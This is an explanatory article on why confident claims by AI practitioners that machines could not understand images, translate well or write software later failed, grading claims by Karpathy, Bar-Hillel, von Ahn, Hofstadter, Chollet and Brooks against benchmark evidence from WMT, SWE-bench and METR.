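# Why confident practitioner claims that AI cannot do a task failed

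## What counts as a claim that AI cannot do a task, and when has it failed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems to do tasks that people use intelligence for, such as translating text, writing programs or interpreting pictures. For as long as the field has existed, people have claimed that such systems could not do certain tasks. Between 2010 and 2020, engineers, executives and researchers in the field made some of the more confident claims, about translation, programming and open-ended reasoning. AI systems have since done many of those tasks.

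An *impossibility claim* is a public statement that AI cannot do a given task, whether ever, by a given method, or before a given date. A *practitioner* is someone who builds AI or software systems, or who runs an organisation that does. This excludes economists, philosophers and journalists, who have also made many impossibility claims. Practitioners are more interesting because they knew the systems at first hand, so simple ignorance of the technology does not explain their mistakes.

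A collection of claims selected because they failed cannot show how often such claims fail. The failure rate also depends on the claims that held, which people seldom retell.

### The technology in brief

In *machine learning*, a person writes a procedure that adjusts a program's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples, rather than writing the rules that turn an input into an output, as in ordinary programming. *Deep learning* applies this to neural networks, which are made of many layers of simple calculations, with each layer feeding the next. A network's adjustable numbers are called weights. The training procedure runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, shifts every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this very many times.

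For years the examples mostly had to be *labelled data*, which are examples that people have marked with the right answer. The best-known collection is ImageNet, a database of photographs sorted under nouns. According to teaching slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025), its makers paid tens of thousands of online workers to sort the photographs, which took two years and produced more than three million labelled images. ImageNet also served as a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test questions on which researchers compare systems. In one comparison, quoted by the research group AI Impacts, a person got an estimated 5.1% of 1,500 sample images wrong, and a network called GoogLeNet got 6.8% wrong.

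*Pretraining* removes most of the need for labels because the model learns to predict a missing or next piece of a large body of data, and the data itself contains the right answer. A *large language model* is a neural network pretrained on very large amounts of text and then trained further to follow instructions or solve problems. One example is the model in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which learned to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a document and accepts images as well as text.

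### Four strengths of claim

"AI cannot do this" can mean several different things, and speakers rarely say which.

The boldest version of the claim is that no method will ever do the task. A single success refutes this, and only a proof can confirm it, however many attempts have failed. Claims about translation or humour do not come with a proof like Alan Turing's, which showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

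The claim *not by this method* is narrower, because it fails only if the named method succeeds. One example, still unresolved, is in the newsletter Understanding AI. Its article *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reported a test in June 2026 of two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both reasoned about geometry roughly as well as young children, and the article suggests that superhuman performance may require new architectures. That suggestion would be undermined if a larger model of the same design reached superhuman performance, but not if a model with a new design did, although people would no doubt argue over how new the design was.

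Claims that AI will not do a task before a certain date are the easiest to grade. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes one in *On overexcitable children*. After ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat system, scored a D on the economist Bryan Caplan's midterm, Caplan bet that no AI would get A's on his exams before 2029. Three months later GPT-4 earned an A on the same exam, though its training data ended before the exam became public. Caplan cited a technicality to hold off conceding the bet, but said publicly that he had been wrong. A claim of this kind can be proved wrong at any time before its date, but can't be confirmed until that date arrives. Andrej Karpathy led the computer vision team for Tesla's Autopilot from 2017 to 2022 and has worked at OpenAI twice. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any intellectual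 work a person can, was still a decade away, which can't be confirmed before the mid-2030s.

The weakest version is *not today*, which claims only that current systems cannot do the task. Later progress does not refute it, but it goes out of date, sometimes very fast. Until recently, leading models had trouble reading an analogue clock or counting the items in a picture. In the June 2026 test, Understanding AI found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many of the image problems that had stumped the best models a year earlier. In early 2026, Karpathy said that coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software on their own, "basically didn't work before December" and basically worked afterwards (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2026). Someone who dismissed them in November would have been right at the time, but that view was out of date by the new year.

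These versions overlap. Anyone who says "never" is also saying "not before 2030" and "not today", and is ruling out every method, so the stronger claim can fail in more ways. But the available evidence usually supports the weakest version. The speaker sees a system fail, which establishes "not today", and then says something closer to "never". That stronger claim needs a reason to expect the failure to last, and the reason has to be checked separately.

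### How to grade a claim

Three questions decide whether a claim has failed:

1. Has a system done the task at the level the speaker stated?
2. Did it use the means that the speaker called inadequate?
3. Did it succeed within the time for which the speaker ruled success out?

A claim that AI will never do a task has failed if the answer to the first question is yes. A claim about a method has failed only if the answer to the second question is also yes, and a claim about a date only if the answer to the third is also yes. For a claim that AI cannot do a task today, the date is the day the claim was made.

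The level of performance causes the most trouble in practice. By the time of the ImageNet comparison above, it was wrong to say that a network could not sort photographs at all, but still right, on those 1,500 images, to say that it could not do so as accurately as a careful person. Critics can raise the level afterwards to rescue a failed claim, and enthusiasts can lower it to say that a claim has failed, so graders have to use the level in the original wording, even when that wording is vague.

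The claim and the reason given for it also need separate grades. Someone who said in 2012 that "computers cannot explain jokes today, because they have no bodies" would have been right about the computers but possibly wrong about the reason. Someone can also describe correctly what makes a task hard and then wrongly conclude that nobody will manage it.

### A worked example: Obama and the scale

On 22 October 2012 Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, published a blog post about a photograph. The White House photographer Pete Souza had taken it in August 2010 at the University of Texas. It shows an aide, Marvin Nicholson, weighing himself while President Obama, behind him, presses a toe on the scale. Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, asked what a computer would need in order to understand the picture as a person does, and answered with a list. A viewer grasps,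 he wrote, that:

- the picture shows a group of people in a hallway;
- there are three mirrors, so some of the people are reflections;
- one of them is Obama, recognisable from a few pixels of face and from the suits around him;
- another is standing on a scale, which is barely visible, so that the viewer infers it largely from his pose;
- Obama's foot is resting lightly on top of the scale, which is a fact about the scene in three dimensions;
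- a scale measures force, so the extra push makes it read too high;
- the man being weighed cannot see the foot and probably cannot feel it;
- people are self-conscious about their weight, and the reading is about to confuse him;
- the onlookers find his coming confusion funny, so the viewer is reasoning about what some people think about another person's thoughts;
- the culprit is the president, which makes it funnier still.

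(The "hallway" was in fact a volleyball locker room. Karpathy got the joke anyway.)

Karpathy compared this with what the field could do. Researchers tested their systems on ImageNet, which required one label for each whole image, and on a similar contest that also required boxes around the objects. Other work dealt with poses and actions, but he called it all "specific, disconnected" and said it "only half works". He described the state of the field as "pathetic" compared with the task, and his title included the words "we are really, really far away". He still describes the post on his blog's index page as a depressing look at the field "for those who like to think that AI is anywhere close".

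Karpathy was well placed to judge. According to his old university page, he did his doctoral work with Fei-Fei Li, who had created ImageNet. But his timing was unlucky, because he wrote in the middle of the great breakthroughs in computer vision, which the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Recent progress in image recognition* places between 2011 and 2015.

In the post, Karpathy also doubted some people's view that a good learning algorithm and a lot more images, video and "maybe text" would be enough. He thought that crucial pieces were missing and that getting the right data in the right form would be as hard as drawing the inferences. He asked, for example, how anyone would even begin to collect data on how a scale works. He found it a "seemingly inescapable conclusion" that computers might also need embodiment, meaning a body and years of experience in the world.

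**Has a system done it?** By 2023, a system had probably explained why this photograph is funny. The evidence is second-hand: in the forum thread *Can AI Truly Understand This Simple Image?*, started by jack action, one participant recalled Karpathy reporting that GPT-4 had explained the joke. Another participant relayed Karpathy's caveat that the picture, or something derived from it, may have been in the training data. This caveat is serious because his post, which spelled out the joke point by point, had been online for a decade, so a model could have learned the answer without working anything out. *Revisiting Karpathy’s “State of Computer Vision and AI”* (Eversberg, 2024) returned to the same photograph in October 2024 to assess twelve years of progress, but a retest on so famous an image has the same problem.

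Other pictures are therefore better evidence. In a trial from September 2023, Roboflow's *GPT-4 with Vision* reports, the model explained correctly why a meme about computer vision was funny, though it misread one of the labels. (GPT-4 declines by design to identify people in photographs, so a refusal to name Obama would not show that it could not recognise him.) For larger samples there is a survey by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs*, who ran eleven models on existing tests of visual humour and set the scores beside the human results from the original papers:

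| Task | Best model tested | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the caption that fits a New Yorker cartoon | 82.3% | 94.0% |
| Choose the moral of a comic | 84.7% | 91.3% |
| Choose the title of a comic | 83.3% | 97.5% |
| Fill in the blank in a question about a meme | 60.4% | 81.9% |
| Say whether an image is humorous | 74.7% | 85.0% |

People outscore the models on every row, but the models in the survey were far from the strongest of 2026. One was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and the rest were fairly small open-weight models. Some scores also look odd. One of the larger models got 22% on the cartoon captions, where guessing among five options would give 20%, and 13% on counting characters, where a much smaller model got 85%. That looks more like trouble with answer format than an inability to count. Still, Nandy, Seetharaman and colleagues (2026), in *CaRGo-T*, also describe humour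 that mixes image and text as a significant challenge for current models. They organised the model's reasoning as a graph of causes and effects, which raised scores on understanding such humour by roughly 1 to 20% over other reasoning methods.

The answer depends on what "as you or I do" means. If it means explaining the joke, models can do that for many pictures. If it means matching people across visual humour in general, the models in these tests had not done so, and the tests don't show how the best current models would do.

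AI succeeded largely by the means he doubted. One example is Flamingo, a model from the AI company DeepMind. In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) took a language model pretrained on text, kept its weights fixed, and connected it to a vision model through new layers. They trained those layers on images, video and text from the web, including some 43 million web pages, none of it annotated for machine learning. The system, which had no body and had never interacted with the world, could then answer questions about pictures after seeing a handful of examples.

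One of their experiments bears on the question about the scale. In a small version of Flamingo, they replaced the language model with one pretrained on a smaller and less carefully filtered collection of text. The score on a test that requires outside knowledge fell from 42.1 to 34.4, although the visual side had not changed. Much of the system's information about the things in a picture evidently came from the text used to train its language model. Nobody had to gather data specifically about scales, because people had already written about scales, weight and practical jokes, and a model has to learn something about each to predict text well.

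Karpathy was more nearly right about the form of the data. Alayrac and colleagues also compared two sets of captioned images for training a small vision model. The set with better and longer descriptions was about a sixth the size of the other but gave higher accuracy on ImageNet, 40.8% against 35.2%. Karpathy had also allowed for a learning architecture he could barely imagine, and the designs behind Flamingo and GPT-4 did not exist in 2012. His suggestion that a machine might need a body to get this far turned out to be wrong, as did most of his doubt about data and learning algorithms.

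His forecast is too vague to grade on whether it failed within the time he ruled out, because he gave no date. GPT-4 appeared a little over ten years after the post, and readers can reasonably disagree about whether that counts as "really, really far away". The claim was true when he made it in 2012, since no system then came near the task.

The list was a good account of what a viewer has to know, but the outlook did not follow from it. Because a person can set out the knowledge item by item, it seemed that someone would have to supply it to the machine the same way, or else let the machine live through it. Jack action reasoned similarly about a different visual joke in the forum thread in 2023, failing to see how "a bunch of statistical analysis" could work. In both cases, the difficulty of imagining a method was taken as evidence that there was none.

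## What was said about translation, and how well do machines translate now?

Half a century before Karpathy's post, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel also assumed that a method he could not imagine could not exist. He was an insider who had organised a conference on machine translation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1952. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, based his argument on a short passage from a children's story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The passage continues, "The box was in the pen," and ends with John very happy.

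A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Other languages use different words for the two, so a translator has to choose. The story never mentions sizes, but people choose the playpen at once because they know a toy box fits inside a playpen and not inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer make this choice, except by an arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example.

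The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that the meaning of an ambiguous word becomes clear once one sees enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to those words. His colleagues asked why nobody could give the machine that knowledge. He wrote that this would take a "universal encyclopedia", which was "utterly chimerical". People know endlessly many facts because they can infer them. For example, anyone who knows that a room holds eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five and fewer than nine. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

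In 1960 Bar-Hillel ruled out good automatic translation only for "the foreseeable future". Two years later, in *The Future of Machine Translation*, he wrote that the quality of automatic translation, even on scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators" (Bar-Hillel, 1962). He also set aside the idea of using machines that learn as premature, which it was in 1962, but that approach eventually worked.

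### Von Ahn's fifteen to twenty years

Luis von Ahn, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, helped invent the distorted-letter tests that websites use to keep out automated programs. In *Duolingo* (2011), a TEDx talk, he introduced the language-learning service of that name, whose learners were meant to translate the Web as they practised. He said computers could not do the translation instead because machine translation was not yet good enough and "probably won't be for the next 15 to 20 years".

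Part of his reason was that the systems made so many mistakes that a reader could not trust even the sentences they got right. He showed a Japanese forum post about the programming language JavaScript, which software had translated as "How many times like the wind, a pole, and the dragon?" In the abstract of a talk at Microsoft, von Ahn acknowledged that Google Translate was getting better at conveying the gist, but complained that the prose gave him a headache after a few lines.

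This impossibility claim is unusually easy to assess because it has a task, a rough standard and a date. Von Ahn had a stake in it because he hoped to pay for free language lessons by selling the learners' translations.

### Hofstadter and the towels

By 2018 Google Translate had moved to neural networks, and some journalists were suggesting that human translators might be an endangered species. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had translated Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin*, tested that idea in *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018), an essay for The Atlantic. He began with a test that looked easy, a passage about a couple whose house has everything in pairs, including "his car and her car, his towels and her towels", and finally his library "and hers".

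The difficulty is that the French words for "his" and "her" agree with the thing owned, not the owner. *Voiture* (car) is feminine, so "his car" and "her car" are both *sa voiture*. *Serviettes* (towels) is plural, so "his towels" and "her towels" are both *ses serviettes*. Google Translate produced "sa voiture et sa voiture, ses serviettes et ses serviettes", which no longer distinguishes the owners, and made the second library plural. A translator has to recognize that the contrast is the point of the remark and add words to preserve it, as Hofstadter did with *sa voiture à elle et sa voiture à lui* (roughly, "her own car and his own car").

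He then had his French version machine-translated into English. This should have been easier, since the French now made clear who owned what, but the result was "his own car and his own car", with the same error for the towels and the libraries.

Translations of longer passages were worse. A German sentence about the exclusion of female scholars came out as "scientists did not question anyway". In the translation of a Chinese memoir, a man called Zhongshu who supervised graduate students became a graduate student, and his name was translated as "the book".

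Hofstadter concluded that the program handled strings of letters with no ideas behind them, and that even much bigger databases would not help. He thought a machine could in principle translate novels, poems and jokes one day, but only when machines were "as filled with ideas, emotions, and experiences as human beings are". He believed this was "extremely far away", or at least fervently hoped so. He had admitted earlier that the prospect of machines replacing translators "frightens and revolts me".

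Hofstadter's essay is much more careful than its reputation suggests. Longreads' *translation is messy* (2018) retold it under a headline stating that Google Translate would never be very good at translation, which Hofstadter had not written.

### The replies

Victor Mair, a scholar of Chinese, answered Hofstadter in *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. He translated the memoir passage himself before looking at Hofstadter's version, and agreed that faults in the machine's version were easy to find. He thought Hofstadter was applying the wrong standard, because such systems are useful for getting the gist of a text in a language one can't read. Though he was defending Google Translate, he too wrote that nobody "in their right mind" would expect a machine to do as well as a skilled and creative human translator.

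Commenters on the post raised sharper objections. Yuval, a doctoral student in language processing, pointed out that researchers were already working on ways to bring context and world knowledge into translation systems, and that Hofstadter's explanations of particular errors could only be guesses. Another commenter, David Marjanović, noted that the German text had *in frage* with a small *f*, where one would expect a capital. Without the capital, *frage* looks like a form of the verb "to ask", which may be why the translation said the scientists did "not question anyway". Hofstadter had attributed the mistranslation to an absence of ideas, but the odd spelling alone might explain it.

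The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit (2018) disputed Hofstadter's conclusion in *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI*. He accepted that Google Translate usually fell short of good human translators, but compared the rest of the argument to claiming that because aeroplanes don't flap their wings, they don't fly. He thought a translation should be judged by how good it is. Hofstadter had described letting ideas slosh about in his mind before looking for words, and Shallit asked for proof that this was the only way to translate. He noted that people translate passages about war without having been in one. Machines could already produce mediocre translations without human-like experience, and he saw no good reason to think that excellent ones required it.

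That last step doesn't prove that the machines would improve, since a method can be good enough for mediocre translation and never get better. But Shallit didn't need to prove it, because Hofstadter was the one who had made a claim about what good translation requires, and he had supported it with an account of his own habits and a list of one system's errors.

### What changed in the machines

The version of Google Translate that von Ahn complained about translated phrase by phrase. Its software had counted how often each short sequence of words in one language matched a sequence in the other across a large collection of human translations. It split a new sentence into short sequences, looked up likely translations and arranged them into text that resembled the target language. Words more than a few places apart had little influence on each other.

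The neural system that Hofstadter tested turned each sentence into numbers and produced the translation piece by piece, basing each piece on the full sentence and the pieces before it. It still learned mainly from translated sentences. Large language models first learn from far more text, most of it never translated, and can take in a whole document at once.

Seeing the whole page helps a system translate possessives. *Ses intentions* can mean his intentions or hers, and a system that sees only that sentence may have to guess, even if an earlier sentence identifies the person. But the system must also be able to use such clues. In *"Human parity" in machine translation*, another Language Log post, Google Translate gave masculine pronouns to a woman called Camille, a name that either sex can have, and still did so when the name was changed to Marie. Hofstadter's sentence also contained everything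 a human reader needed.

So Bar-Hillel was right, against Weaver, that context alone was not enough. Pretraining supplied the missing knowledge, much as it did for the photograph of Obama. People write about toy boxes in playpens, not in fountain pens, and French authors have little reason to write *sa voiture et sa voiture*.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, documented part of the change. From 2016 he collected simple sentences that translation programs got wrong, and in *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences*, Davis (2023) tried them on six systems. One was "The mechanic we called to fix the clocks has stopped working." French uses different verbs for a person who stops working and a machine that does, so the sentence poses the same kind of problem as the box in the pen. Three systems, including the ChatGPT of the time, used the verb for a machine. When Davis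 changed the sentence to several mechanics, a clock and a dishwasher, only Microsoft's Bing Chat, which presumably ran on GPT-4, got it right. But it translated "They gave birth" with the masculine *ils*. Bing Chat failed ten of the tests, while the four other systems that completed the set failed 12 to 14. Davis had picked the sentences because programs failed on them, and warned readers not to treat them as a benchmark.

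### How well machines translate now

The best regular evidence comes from WMT, an annual conference on machine translation that has people grade the output. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 systems. It used recent texts so that the systems were less likely to have seen them in training, and for news, speech and social media it picked passages that a program had predicted would be hard. For most languages, professional translators marked each error as minor or major and gave the passage a score from 0 to 100. They graded professional human translations in the same way.

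| Languages | Human translation | Best machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |

(Different people graded each language, so the scores are comparable only within a row.)

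The human translation reached the top group, meaning no system was clearly better, in only six of the 15 language pairs that included a human translation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top group in 14 of 16 pairs, and in ten of those it matched or beat the human translation.

Machine translations had overtaken human ones not long before. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) re-examined WMT's most detailed gradings and found that human translations came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs from 2024. WMT (2026) announced that any reference translations in its 2026 round would be machine output that people had edited or software had selected.

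The phrase "better than the human translation" needs some care, though. Kim and colleagues found that graders marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human passages, depending on the language pair. Kocmi and colleagues point out that these translations are not necessarily checked as thoroughly as a sworn translation or a published novel would be. The graders' own tastes may also have affected the results, and graders agreed only weakly with one another on Chinese and Japanese.

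Even the top system often scored below 90 on a passage. In specialised tests, systems had trouble with non-standard input, technical terms and, for some languages, gender, a problem Hofstadter had also pointed out.

Machine translation results vary widely among languages with little written text. In Icelandic, which has a few hundred thousand speakers, the best system trailed the human translator by ten points, and the next best was another nine behind. In Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, Gemini beat the human translator, perhaps helped by Bhojpuri's closeness to Hindi, but a specialised system that did very well in Chinese and Czech scored only 1.7 out of 100. The results for Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, are hard to use. The best machine scored 9.8 out of 100 and the professional translator 9.6, and the graders barely agreed with one another, so something probably went wrong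 with the test.

Checking is also harder in smaller languages. For *In the Blind* (2026), Kanojia, Lo and colleagues had seven models translate 3,277 documents for WMT's 2026 round and used automatic scoring programs to choose the best version of each. For Belarusian, 63 of the 198 chosen translations were in the wrong language, mostly Ukrainian. For Kazakh, 54 of 198 were in the wrong language, nearly all Russian. The programs had scored fluent text in a neighbouring language above a correct translation, and an English speaker who reads neither language might not notice.

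**Literature.** The early sceptics were surest about fiction. Time's *Translation Trouble*, an article about his work in the 1950s, reported that Bar-Hillel had given up all hope that a machine could acceptably translate a real work of literature. In the 2025 evaluation, fiction got the highest marks of any kind of text, with the best systems scoring 98.3 in Chinese and 98.4 in Japanese. But the English source was two chapters of one amateur story from a fan-fiction site, which the researchers had not selected for difficulty. They also noted that graders who look for errors may give high marks to an error-free translation that loses the author's voice. These scores show that machines can translate plain storytelling accurately, but they are weak evidence about how well machines translate writers like Pushkin.

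### Grading the claims

Bar-Hillel's prediction of "never" has failed. WMT did not test the scientific articles he had in mind, but the opinion columns and social media threads it did test are probably no easier. The pen sentence has been in print since 1960, so it is as poor a test as the Obama photograph, and Davis's mechanics are better evidence. Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world, but wrong to assume that someone would have to write the encyclopedia for the machine.

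The earliest date von Ahn gave was 2026, but the best systems were beating professional translations in several major languages by 2024 and 2025. He was too pessimistic by only a couple of years, and he did say "probably". His worry about trust still applies, because readers who don't know the original language cannot tell which sentences are wrong, and they are less likely to check when there are fewer errors.

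Mair's remark was a fair description of 2018. Whether it still holds depends on how skilled a translator machines are compared with. For Chinese to English, the pair Mair was discussing, the human translation came 12th out of 16 in WMT's 2023 grading. But graders had found errors in 87% of its passages, so it was hardly the work of the sensitive and experienced translator Mair described.

Hofstadter's essay was right about Google Translate in January 2018, but its forecast has failed for everyday prose, whether or not language models have ideas. If they don't, good translation didn't require ideas, and if they do, machines with ideas were not extremely far away. Hofstadter was also mostly wrong that more data would not help, although progress also took new training methods and designs. The forecast is still open for poems, puns and literary novels. At the end of the essay, Hofstadter offers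 to bow out once a translation engine writes a witty verse novel in strict rhyming metre, and nothing in the WMT evaluations comes close to that.

Translation quality alone does not settle what happens to translators' jobs. An office can replace its translators with a worse machine because the machine is cheap. Philipp Angermeyer, another commenter on Mair's post, complained in 2018 that public institutions were already doing so. A client can also keep paying a person for a translation that a machine could match, because someone has to be responsible for a contract or a court document. Bar-Hillel expected machines to produce drafts and people to correct them, and thought this was the best use of both. Hofstadter foresaw the same arrangement but called it "a recipe for mediocrity at best".

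## What was said about writing software, and what happened?

Several practitioners said in print that AI was nowhere near being able to program. Programming was the job that practitioners knew best, since most of them did it. It also leaves less room for error than translation, because a computer runs a program exactly as written, while a reader can often make do with a clumsy translation.

### Three claims

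The mildest claim came from the management scholars Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), they wrote that nobody had yet seen software that could create good software, and that attempts so far had been "abject failures". They offered this as one of several signs that coming up with new ideas would remain human work.

François Chollet, the Google engineer who created the deep learning library Keras, went much further in May 2017. In *The limitations of deep learning*, on the Keras Blog, he wrote that even with hundreds of thousands or millions of product descriptions, each paired with the source code engineers had written for it, "you could not train a deep learning model" to turn a new description into working code. He said anything that needed reasoning, "like programming, or applying the scientific method", was out of reach for deep learning models "no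 matter how much data you throw ...". He based this on the kind of function a neural network computes.

Chollet's claim covered more than networks trained on labelled pairs, like those in his example. In a companion post, the Keras Blog's *The future of deep learning*, he wrote that his points applied to any form of machine learning, including self-supervised learning (pretraining is one kind) and reinforcement learning. He did expect machines to write programs eventually, by searching through possible programs and by building loops, lists and other programming elements into the networks. He considered this far more tractable than generating source code directly.

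The third claim is from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had run MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the robot maker iRobot. His essay *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* lists seven things AI could not do, and the sixth is "Write or debug a computer program". Brooks asked how far away we were from systems that could read, debug, improve and write code, and answered "not even in the same galaxy". Robohub's *Rodney Brooks on the future of robotics and AI* (2018) dates the essay to 15 July 2018.

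Brooks supported this with two small experiments. For the first, he wrote a very short C routine, replaced every meaningful name with a single letter, and asked two colleagues what it did. One wrote a program to call the routine, but the program kept crashing, and this colleague guessed that the routine went through a linked list (a chain of items, each pointing to the next). The other worked out on paper that it reversed the list. When Brooks restored the names, both found the routine straightforward.

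For the second, he took a procedure from Apple's TextEdit program, which decides which of two text encodings should come first in a list, and wrote down everything he could infer from it. He guaranteed that no AI program could do the same. (Brooks seems to have slipped himself. He concluded that the procedure favours encodings with one byte per character, but the code puts Unicode first, as does the comment above it, and Unicode often needs more than one.)

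Brooks also mentioned Turing's proof that no general method can tell whether any given program will stop, but that limit applies to human programmers too, and as Brooks said, they get by with rules of thumb and experiments. His best evidence was that if anyone had built a system that understood his short routine, "it would be in everyone's IDE" (the editor programmers work in).

### The specification argument

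Programmers also had an argument that didn't depend on any view about neural networks. In *Clean Code* (2008), a popular manual, the software engineer Robert C. Martin said it was nonsense to expect, as some people did, that machines would soon generate programs from specifications. He argued that anyone who specifies requirements in enough detail for a machine to execute them is already programming: "Such a specification is code." The web comic CommitStrip turned the argument into a joke in 2016. One character looks forward to the day when a comprehensive and precise specification will be enough and nobody will need coders, and a programmer points out that the industry's term for such a specification is "code".

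Brooks made much the same complaint about existing systems that generated code from English. He wrote that their users had to move from specifying complex code to specifying "complex mathematical relationships".

Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. A program settles what the computer will do in every case that can arise.
2. A description that settles all the same cases has to contain all the same decisions.
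3. Making those decisions exactly is the hard part of programming.
4. So whoever writes the description has done the programming, and the machine has saved them only some typing.

The first three steps are roughly right. The fourth doesn't follow, because it assumes that the person who wants the program has to make every decision. Clients have always given engineers a few pages and let them fill in the rest from what they already know. Many different programs would also satisfy a client, so the description only has to be long enough to rule out the bad ones that a competent engineer might otherwise write.

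Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had attacked a similar idea in 1967. In *Why programming is a good medium for expressing poorly understood and sloppily-formulated ideas*, he called it a "widespread superstition" that nobody can write a program without first formulating extremely precisely what it should do.

A language model gets the requirements that nobody stated from its training data, which includes a great deal of public code and programmers' arguments about it. Suppose a dentist asks for a website where patients can book, move and cancel appointments, with a reminder the day before. The dentist doesn't mention that two patients can't have the same slot, that the site shouldn't store passwords as plain text, or that the reminder has to use local time. All of these conventions appear many times in the training data.

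If the dental practice already has software, the model can read that too. Brooks's first experiment showed that much of a program's meaning is in its names. He saw this as an obstacle because earlier debugging programs had treated names as anonymous symbols. But a language model reads them as words. An agent can also run what it has written and learn from the errors, and the dentist can look at a first version and say what is wrong with it.

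Neither a model nor a human engineer could work out whether a patient who cancels an hour beforehand has to pay. Someone at the practice has to decide that. The specification argument is right that such decisions don't go away, but the person who makes them doesn't have to be a programmer. There is still a danger that the model will guess without telling anyone.

### From single functions to a day's work

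The first clear evidence against Chollet came four years after his post. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) described OpenAI's Codex, a language model trained further on Python code from the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers gave Codex 164 small problems, each giving a function's name and a description of what it should do, and tested the code it wrote. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with a single attempt, while GPT-3, a general language model, solved none. When Codex made 100 attempts at each problem, at least one was correct for 70.2% of the problems.

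This was a small version of Chollet's example. Nobody had to assemble his collection of descriptions and code, because programmers routinely write comments next to their code. In 2021, a version of Codex went into GitHub Copilot, an assistant inside the programmer's editor. Three years earlier, Brooks had said such a tool would turn up in the IDE.

Programming contests are harder because contestants have to devise an algorithm. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaCode generated a very large number of candidate programs, discarded those that failed the sample tests, and finished around the middle of the field in contests on the site Codeforces. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the International Collegiate Programming Contest world finals, where the best human team solved 11. But contest problems are short and completely specified, so they leave out much of what makes ordinary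 software hard to write.

Repairing real software is a better test. For *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected 2,294 issues that users had reported in 12 Python projects. The model gets the report and the project's code and has to write a fix, which the researchers check with the tests that the human fix passed. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, fixed 1.96% of the issues. Other researchers later selected 500 issues that people had judged to be fair. Commenters in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, put the best score at about 64% in the spring of 2025 and 75% that August. The cleaner set of problems explains part of the rise since 2023, but far from all of it. The commenter who gave these figures was complaining that progress was too slow, because a well-known forecast had predicted 85% by then.

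The usual benchmarks were getting too easy by then, and the research nonprofit METR had begun to measure the length of tasks that agents could complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. As the blog emptysqua.re explains, METR paid people extra for speed or success and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then fitted a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the human time rises, and the horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A five-hour horizon therefore refers to how long people take, not how long the model works.

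The figures below come from emptysqua.re, the LessWrong thread, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
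| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The best time horizon rose from 50 minutes to 12 hours in a year, which is nearly four doublings. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January 2026 that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. But she didn't treat the 12-hour figure as precise, because METR's tasks had become too easy to separate the best models and the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

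Others have found more reasons to distrust the exact numbers. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a plausible error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the estimated speed of progress is more reliable than the estimated level.

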